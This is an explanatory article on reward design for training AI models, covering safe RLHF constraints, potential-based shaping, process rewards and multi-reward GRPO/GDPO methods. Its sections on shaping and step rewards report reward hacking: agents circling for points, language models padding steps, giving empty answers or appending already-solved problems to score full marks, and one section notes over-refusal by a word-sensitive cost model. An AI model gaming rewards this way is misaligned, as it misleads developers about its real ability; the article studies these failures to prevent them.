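Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter rule. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can meet such a limit and still give harmful answers. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second answer is harmful.

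Their method, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so a very safe answer can't make up for a harmful one. In the example, the average becomes 2.5 and breaks the limit. They compared it with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Starting model | Method | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
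| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO did better on every measure, but it was trained with the same cost model that produced the first column of percentages, which probably makes it look better than it is. On a different mix of prompts, GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

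### Impossible limits and unstable training

Some limits are impossible to meet. No single quote for the four deliveries has a mean absolute error below 9 minutes. If the company set a limit of 8 minutes, the multiplier in the earlier example would grow by at least 2 at every step, until the squared error hardly mattered. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that keeps growing as a warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

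Training can also fail to settle even when the limit is achievable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a problem in which one variable is updated to raise the product x × y and the other to lower it. The solution is at zero, but the plain updates circle around it. With a step size of 0.1, each update ends about 0.5% further away than the last. For simple problems, only the average over all the steps is guaranteed to approach the solution, but developers release the last model.

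Li and colleagues address this by predicting the next gradient and using it to correct each update. They prove that the last iterate then converges in an idealised setting and that a real network gets close to the solution. The proof assumes that some model can meet every limit with some margin. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, likewise warns that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce limits only weakly.

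### Limits that fail on new data

A model that meets a limit in training can still break it in use. If the hospital has only 50 sick patients from group A, one more missed case raises that group's miss rate by 2 percentage points, which is the entire permitted gap.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) adds two precautions to Safe RLHF. During training, the method adds a safety margin to the average cost, and this margin is larger when costs vary more. After training, it tests the model on held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound for the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

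In 30 trials with a small model, all 30 candidates passed the final test and none broke the limit, so the trials didn't show how well the test catches models that do. In a single comparison at five increasingly strict limits, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, while the new method met all five. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful when people are looking for ways round a model's safeguards.

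Limits on driving are easy to interpret. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan a car's path and required it to follow each of three rules in 99% of scenes: cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area and go in the right direction. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same scene and divides the differences in score by their standard deviation.

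If designers add up the reward and the penalties before this division, a change in one multiplier alters the influence of all the others. A rule whose results barely vary between attempts also has little influence, even with a large multiplier. In one run, the drivable-area rule had almost the maximum weight and still missed its target. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise each signal separately and apply the multipliers afterwards. Their results on difficult test scenes include a version with PPO, an older algorithm:

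| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress score | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Limits, GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
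| Limits, PPO | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The first three columns of results are for real scenes. With fixed weights, the car made more progress but left the drivable area more often than before training. Limits reversed this, but the GRPO model still stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic ones, well short of 99%.

Girgis and colleagues also trained language models to write short solutions to school mathematics problems, with limits on wrong and badly formatted answers. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 88.7% right, averaging 257 tokens (short pieces of text). A model trained with GDPO, a recent method for combining rewards, averaged 127 tokens but got only 76.8% right.

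### Limits on a bad measure

How well a constraint works depends on the quantity it limits. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model scored answers more on alarming words than on meaning. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, one answer was that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model scored that answer as unsafe.

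Part of the problem is that Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on both safety labels and comparisons between pairs of answers. Five answers to one prompt have five labels but ten comparisons. If all five are safe, the comparisons still push the least safe one towards a higher cost, and can outweigh its label.

On Dai and colleagues' own test data, the cost models classified about 85–96% of answers correctly. But when Pandit and colleagues applied the Safe RLHF cost model to 1,000 of the Safe RLHF system's answers to new prompts, it rated only 94 as safe. A classifier they trained directly on safe and unsafe labels rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. When a cost model marks this many harmless answers as harmful, the multiplier can keep rising until the language model stops giving them, however useful they are.

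Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to cost above the limit, like the one that solves the cosine problem. They proved that a large enough coefficient keeps the average cost close to the limit, but they chose a moderate value by trying several, which brings back some of the tuning that constraints are meant to avoid. In comparisons on 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half, people preferred their model to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Because they changed both the cost model and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

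## Reward shaping: adding intermediate rewards

A limit or a penalty is useful only if training also has a main reward to increase, and in many tasks the model almost never receives that reward. Suppose a robot needs ten correct moves in a row to open a door, and each move has a 50% chance of being right. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. An attempt with nine correct moves scores zero, the same as an attempt with none, so the robot can't learn from the nine it got right.

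Language models have the same problem. GRPO, the algorithm in the driving experiments, makes a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the task. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate that all eight attempts at a task fail 66% of the time when the model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and 92% of the time when it has a 1% chance.

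Designers therefore add intermediate rewards that guide learning towards the distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. The robot might get a small reward for touching the handle and a larger one for turning it.

### The boat race and the bicycle

Intermediate rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, to be finishing quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to raise this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

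Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had met a similar problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

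### Bonuses that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state (every situation the agent can be in) a number Φ, called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. Let γ be the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. The safe bonus for moving from one state to the next is

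bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Adding this bonus to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses on a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the path ends at s₃ and final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. On an endless path, a γ below 1 shrinks the last term towards zero if the potentials are bounded. The agent's choices cannot affect where it starts, so the bonuses shift every policy's expected total by the same amount, as *HarnessMDP* (2026) shows for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The cancellation fails if the bonus and the rewards use different discounts, or if final states have different potentials, so *Agentic In-Context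 Learning* (2026) lists a matching discount and a final potential of zero as conditions.

The same reasoning applies partway along a path. From any state s, the bonuses lower the long-run value of every available action by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change to the rewards can make a worse policy look best, except multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant.

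An example adapted from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the difference. An agent starts at A and can move back and forth along a line through B, C and D. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move from D to the goal, which gives 100. An ordinary progress bonus adds 3 for each move towards the goal between A and D. The potential-based version uses potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and 0 for the goal, with γ = 1. A lap means going from B to C and back.

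| Route | Original reward | With progress bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 laps, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 laps, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The progress bonus adds 3 on every lap, more than the 2 that the moves subtract, so the agent gets the most reward by never finishing. The potential-based bonus adds 3 on the way to C and subtracts 3 on the return. Every route to the goal receives exactly 9 in bonuses, so the straight route remains best. (With γ below 1, a lap can leave a small remainder, which later bonuses cancel.) In the bicycle example, a potential based on distance from the goal would have penalised the agent for riding away.

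### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that was not potential-based, but the points for targets were also the score that OpenAI trained on. With a potential-based bonus for progress round the course, circling would still have earned more reward than finishing, so the designers needed to reward finishing the race.

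The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly training finds the best policy, or whether it finds it at all. Speed is usually the reason for shaping. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. The first scored the direction and size of each turn, while the second gave −1 per step and +100 at the target. Training was slower with the second reward but reached the same performance by the end.

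A potential helps more when it predicts future reward more accurately. The ideal potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there, since the agent could then choose well by looking one step ahead. Knowing those totals would make training unnecessary, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went as intended 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

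Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial value estimates. A poor potential is therefore a poor first guess that training has to correct. For example, if the potential is based on straight-line distance and a wall stands in front of the goal, the agent first learns to go to the wall. A short training run may end before the agent learns to go around it.

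Designers can also learn intermediate rewards from successful attempts. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) rewards a robot for reaching the kinds of states that successful attempts pass through. The paper proves that this keeps the best policy unchanged, and the method sped up the fine-tuning of both simulated and real robots.

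### Step-by-step rewards for language models

For language models, intermediate rewards often come from a process reward model, which estimates the probability q that each step of a solution is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives log q as one possible reward, which is 0 when q = 1 and −0.69 when q = 0.5.

Training a process reward model requires a label for every step. PRM800K, a widely used collection, contains 800,000 human labels covering 12,000 mathematics problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) instead used a language model to check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. The majority verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

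Other methods reward a step for the change it produces. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes one model that searches for evidence and a second that answers the question after every search. The reward for each search is the rise or fall in the answer's score.

Hu and colleagues measure progress on long computer tasks, such as repairing a retailer's sales database. They generate a correct version of the data and then damage it, so they know what the agent's files should look like after each stage. A program scores the files from 0 to 1 after every turn and rewards the change. Over a whole attempt, the changes add up to the final progress score:

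reward = passed + 0.25 × final progress

Here "passed" is 1 if the agent submits correct work and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues deliberately break the theorem's condition that the final potential be zero. If it were zero, the bonuses would add up to the same total in every attempt at a task, so a group of failed attempts would still tie on total reward.

Breaking the condition can change which policy is best. Any attempt that passes earns 1.25, more than any failure, but the wrong policy can still have the higher average. A policy that passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.19, while one that always gets 90% of the way but never passes averages 0.23.

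### Comparison with rewarding only the final result

The case for step rewards is strongest when the model rarely succeeds. A group of attempts is informative under a pass-or-fail reward only if it includes both a success and a failure. If p is the chance of success and n the number of attempts, the probability of this is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the attempts are independent:

| Chance of success | Informative groups, 8 attempts | Informative groups, 32 attempts |
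|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many developers turn to step rewards because they run too few attempts per task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate everyday apps, using 32 attempts per task and a pass-or-fail reward. Cutting the attempts to eight lowered the success rate by 16.4 percentage points, though it also meant training on less data. Giving partial credit for each test passed lowered the success rate by 1.8 points. Each variant was run only once, so this is weak evidence that partial credit does harm, but partial credit clearly wasn't necessary. Harder tasks need more attempts, however, and therefore more compute. At a 1% chance of success, about 160 attempts are needed to make 80% of groups informative.

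Hu and colleagues' tasks are harder for the models they train. With a 9-billion-parameter model, pass-or-fail training left the average score unchanged at 0.25, while the progress reward raised it to 0.29. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%, but that is only an increase from one task to two out of 18. The progress reward also cut the computing time per training step by almost half.

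Other direct comparisons mostly favour denser rewards, by small margins. *FLARE* (2026) reports gains on all four of its coding benchmarks. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards each search query for the information it adds, reports a gain of 1.6 points over the best method that scores only whole attempts. But *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that the distribution of credit also matters. On retail tasks, an agent trained with a graded reward spread evenly over its turns scored 0.563 on average, compared with 0.484 with a pass-or-fail reward. Concentrating the same credit on the turns that made progress lowered the score from 0.563 to 0.510.

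On mathematics, Rahman and colleagues' best reward model produced an average accuracy of 47.4% across six tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking the final answer. However, the 47.4% result used only the reward model's overall verdict, given after it had explained and judged each step. A version that judged the steps without explaining them reached 44.1%, so the gain may come mostly from more careful judging. On two of the six tests, the gain was one extra problem out of 30.

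### How models exploit step rewards

A process reward model can give fluent writing a high score even when the reasoning is unsound. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics using only scores from process reward models. With one reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

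The other reward model scored a solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the language model was earning a perfect score by answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and so no mistakes. Accuracy might have stayed low with any reward, because the problems were very hard for such a small model, but a useful reward would not have given full marks to answers with no mathematics in them.

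Rahman and colleagues found that how a formula counts steps determines how models exploit it. One of their rewards gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. For a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one, that part contributes 0.30. Splitting the correct work into 19 small steps raises it to 0.38 without fixing the error, and models learned to pad their solutions this way. Another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, and models packed whole solutions into a single step. Adding up log q can also favour fewer steps, since ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct total −1.05, while one step that is 50% likely to be correct scores −0.69. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports single-step solutions, as well as empty and nonsensical ones.

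In Rahman and colleagues' most extreme case, models appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it stopped this.

Padding is like the bicycle riding in circles, because the model earns more for steps that bring it no closer to the answer. Rewarding the change in progress removes that incentive. When Hu and colleagues instead rewarded the current level of progress at every turn, more attempts ran out of space before the agent submitted its work. But rewarding changes doesn't help if the measure of progress is wrong, since a model can still gain by raising a misleading score once. Hu and colleagues therefore accept a task only if 14 attempts to cheat its progress score all earn zero. This check requires knowing the correct result.

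Where no such check exists, developers can still use the final outcome to decide when to stop relying on step rewards. In *RSPO* (2026), the success rate of a model trained only on step rewards in a simulated online shop rose and then fell, even as its reward kept increasing. The paper's method uses step rewards to help exploration but trains the final model on outcomes.

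## Combining several rewards in language model training

A reward based only on the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution even if it switches between languages or is ten times longer than necessary. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts how the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this in 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and format only. For the next model, R1, it added a reward for language consistency, which slightly lowered performance but made the answers easier to read. Developers now combine many more rewards, and how they add them up affects what the model learns.

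### What a current training run rewards

The technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA trained one of its open models. Its rewards and penalties include:

| Aim | How training scores it |
|---|---|
| Working code | A pass or fail from tests that the model can't see |
| Correct format | A penalty on the exact tokens where a tool call or a piece of reasoning is malformed |
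| Following instructions | A check by a program or an AI judge |
| Resisting planted commands | A check that the model did not take the action that an attacker hid in a document |
| Admitting uncertainty | A reward for abstaining, which engineers adjust during training to balance accuracy against hallucination |
| Good conversation | A reward model that compares two answers, using written principles if developers supply them |

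A project's later history often contains the correct fix for a bug, which the model could use to pass even the hidden tests. The engineers therefore deleted that history from the model's copy of the project and blocked attempts to download it.

Other recent runs also reward brevity and style. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA marks some prompts as "low-effort" and bases their reward on both correctness and the number of tokens. Microsoft AI finished training its MAI-Thinking-1 model with a round of reinforcement learning for safety, style and fewer needless refusals, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company explains that it counts unsafe help and unnecessary refusal as defects in the same reward and combines them according to the potential harm.

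For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which covers medical questions, scores each criterion 1 if the answer gets it right, 0 if the answer misses it and −1 if the answer gets it wrong, then averages the scores. It subtracts a length penalty that rises steadily from 0 at 6,144 tokens to 1 at 8,192. An answer with seven criteria right, two missing and one wrong averages 0.6. If it is 7,168 tokens long, halfway through that range, it loses 0.5 and scores 0.1.

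When a reward averages several criteria, many small successes can outweigh one serious fault. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward for using tools is normally the share of required criteria that the model meets. If the model causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes 0.25 × share − 0.25, so even a model that meets every criterion gets zero.

Rubrics also tend to reward whatever is easiest to add. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), training raised the number of answers that met every criterion from 21 to 30 out of 81. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria stayed unmet. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found that a standard rubric reward increased the share of wanted content that answers included by 15.0 percentage points, but made them 3.2 points worse at leaving out unwanted content. Adding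 a reward term for how much of an answer was necessary kept most of the increase in wanted content and turned the 3.2-point decline into a 5.7-point improvement.

The choice of judge can hide such damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a rubric-trained medical model with the untrained version. With a judge from the same model family as the training reward, the trained model scored 17.7 points higher on rubric coverage and 8.2 points lower on physicians' criteria. With an unrelated judge, the gain was 5.5 points and the loss was 28.1.

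### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training runs also subtract a penalty when the model's answers drift away from those of the starting model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability). It is zero if the two models behave identically. The starting model is usually the one that developers have already trained on example answers. λ is a penalty coefficient.

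Suppose a model answers a question politely 10% of the time and curtly 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a curt one. Without a penalty, the best policy is always to be polite. With the penalty, the best probability of each answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / λ)

This gives a polite answer 23% of the time when λ = 1, 45% when λ = 0.5 and more than 99.9% when λ = 0.1. An answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

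The drift penalty is useful because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. A model that drifts far enough may find strange answers that score well for bad reasons. But the penalty discourages useful changes just as much, and developers disagree about whether it is worth using. The five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* did not use one.

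### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm behind several of the experiments in earlier sections. With several rewards, it usually works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16.
2. Each answer gets a score on every reward, and the scores are added up, with weights if the designer has set any.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
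4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how far one update can go.

If four answers have total rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0.82, and the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the second network that PPO trains to predict how much reward each prompt should bring.

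### Why different rewards can give the same signal

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed that step 3 discards information when the total combines several rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for good format:

| First answer | Second answer | Totals | Advantages, GRPO | Advantages, each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
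| Neither | Format only | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Neither | Both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Correct only | Format only | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales every gap between two answers to the same size. As a result, an answer that succeeds in both ways is reinforced no more strongly than one that succeeds in only one way.

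The GDPO method normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. It then normalises the total across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow as designers add rewards.

GDPO doesn't recover every difference. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers each total 1, two from one reward and the third from the other. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, as in the last row of the table, so the advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would make them non-zero.

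Normalising each reward separately also keeps rewards with widely varying scores from dominating, which is why Girgis and colleagues did it for their driving model. *APEX* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation, where a reward for legible text varied much more than rewards for visual quality. With equal weights, training raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.88 but the aesthetic score only from 5.39 to 5.51. With separate normalisation and changing weights, text accuracy reached 0.83 and the aesthetic score 5.92. Each result comes from a single run.

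### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two small models to call software tools, with one reward for choosing the right tool and inputs and another for format. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
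| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could influence GRPO's totals far more. GDPO puts the two on the same scale, so some of its improvement over GRPO may come from changing how much each reward counts. A designer could also do that by adjusting GRPO's weights.

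A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, which reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format (0%). But NVIDIA's later runs on expert-built tasks also left out the division, so the failure may be specific to Liu and colleagues' task.

For mathematics, the rewards were one point for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a difficult competition for school students, were:

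| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long before | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO's accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's for the smallest model and 2.3 points higher for Qwen3-4B. But all three models were less accurate on AIME than before training, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to shorter answers rather than improving the models' mathematics. On four other tests, GDPO scored higher every time for the smallest model. For the two larger models, each method scored higher in about half the comparisons, with gaps of less than one point.

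On programming problems, the researchers gave one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short answers that passed every test. Across four collections of problems, models trained with GDPO passed between 1.1 and 3.3 percentage points more tests than those trained with GRPO, with answers of similar length. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's programs crashed or failed to compile less often and fewer answers were too long.

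### Why an easy reward can win despite a small weight

In the mathematics runs, the smallest model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. Liu and colleagues tried giving length a smaller weight when training the 7B model, but cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only at a weight of 0.25 did the model clearly keep to the length limit less strictly.

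GRPO can cancel a reward's weight altogether, because it normalises the rewards after weighting and adding them. Suppose two answers are both wrong, and only one is short. With a length weight of 0.25, their totals are 0.25 and 0, and their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71, the same as with a weight of 1. On problems the model can't yet solve, training therefore favours short answers as strongly as if length mattered as much as correctness. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so the length weight still has an effect in this case.

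But a weight can have little effect even without this problem. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 50% of the time when it reasons at length and 30% of the time when it stays within the limit. The average reward for each approach is:

| Length weight | Long answers | Short answers | Short answers, length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
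| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With the ordinary length reward, short answers score higher at any weight above 0.2, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change which answers score higher. The last column shows a conditional reward, which counts the easy goal only when the model has met the harder one. A short wrong answer then gets no reward, and a weight of 0.5 is low enough for long answers to score higher. If the model solves a problem equally often with short and long answers, the conditional reward still favours the short answer.

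Liu and colleagues tested a conditional length reward on the 7B model, with these results on AIME:

| Length reward | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | 53.3% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model finally became more accurate than it was before training (55.4%), and the share of its answers that were too long fell far below the original 85.6%. The length weight also became easier to use, because lowering it now steadily increased the share of long answers.

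A conditional reward has no effect until the model sometimes meets the harder goal, so it cannot help a model that gets every answer wrong. Developers can instead make a penalty conditional. In one run on expert-built tasks, NVIDIA penalised a long answer only if its reward was no better than its group's average, and the penalty never exceeded 0.25.

### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights also don't account for how much the model has left to learn about each goal. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model learning to call tools mastered correctness within about 30 training steps and learned the format later. Once every answer scores nearly the same on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but they still affect the total reward.

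Suppose four answers score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a reward the model has almost mastered, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on one it has just started to learn. Only the first answer has any success on the new goal, but the totals are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, so the second answer ranks highest and the first gets an advantage of zero. Normalising each reward separately doesn't solve this, because it enlarges the small differences on the mastered reward to the same size as the useful differences on the new one.

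SAW sets the weights from the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which it recalculates for every batch:

weight = this reward's coefficient ÷ sum of all the rewards' coefficients

In the example, the coefficients are 0.02 for the mastered reward and 1.73 for the new one, so the new reward gets about 99% of the weight and the first answer ranks highest.

He and colleagues added SAW to both GRPO and GDPO. The table shows accuracy on a newer version of the tool-calling test:

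| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 3B | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

SAW helped every time, but by at most one percentage point. The researchers averaged each figure over four rounds of testing, which doesn't remove the effect of chance in training. GDPO without SAW did worse than GRPO on the larger model, so its advantage in Liu and colleagues' tests doesn't hold everywhere. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised the score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO, but the AI judge that gave these scores also supplied the training rewards.

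SAW at least added little to the time per step (less than 3%), while a method that compares the gradients of the separate rewards added 159–189%.

He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time, and they note that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient. The formula also favours rare successes, whether or not they matter. If 1% of answers earn one yes-or-no reward and 90% earn another, the rare one gets 97% of the weight. Like the automatic balancing methods for losses, SAW doesn't account for which goal is more important, so designers have to multiply in their own priorities.

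### Training specialists and merging them

Laboratories can avoid some of these conflicts by not adding all the rewards together. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained separate "teacher" models for software engineering, safety, conversation and other areas, each with its own rewards. A single student model then wrote answers to prompts from every area. At each token, training moved the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher for that area. Training again minimised a KL divergence, this time from a teacher instead of the starting model.

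This gives the student feedback on every token, and designers don't have to fix how many points for code equal one point for safety. They still choose how much training each area gets, though, and some teachers need several rewards of their own. The teacher for instruction-following and factuality, for example, also trained on human-preference rewards, to keep its behaviour from narrowing to whatever the more specific tasks rewarded.

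Merging worked poorly when the teachers and student had learned from different example answers. NVIDIA's engineers suspect that the student's answers were too unfamiliar for the teachers to judge well. They added a short warm-up that trained the student on the teachers' training data.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a similar division into three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. NVIDIA instead trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 kinds of task at once, and found that training on one kind alone caused severe drops on other benchmarks. Such drops are acceptable in a specialist if the merged model learns the missing skills from other teachers.

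### Models with adjustable trade-offs

Each of these methods produces one model with a fixed balance between its goals, but users may want different balances. For example, a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers need different trade-offs between caution and detail. The most direct solution is to train a separate model for every set of reward weights, but this also takes the most compute.

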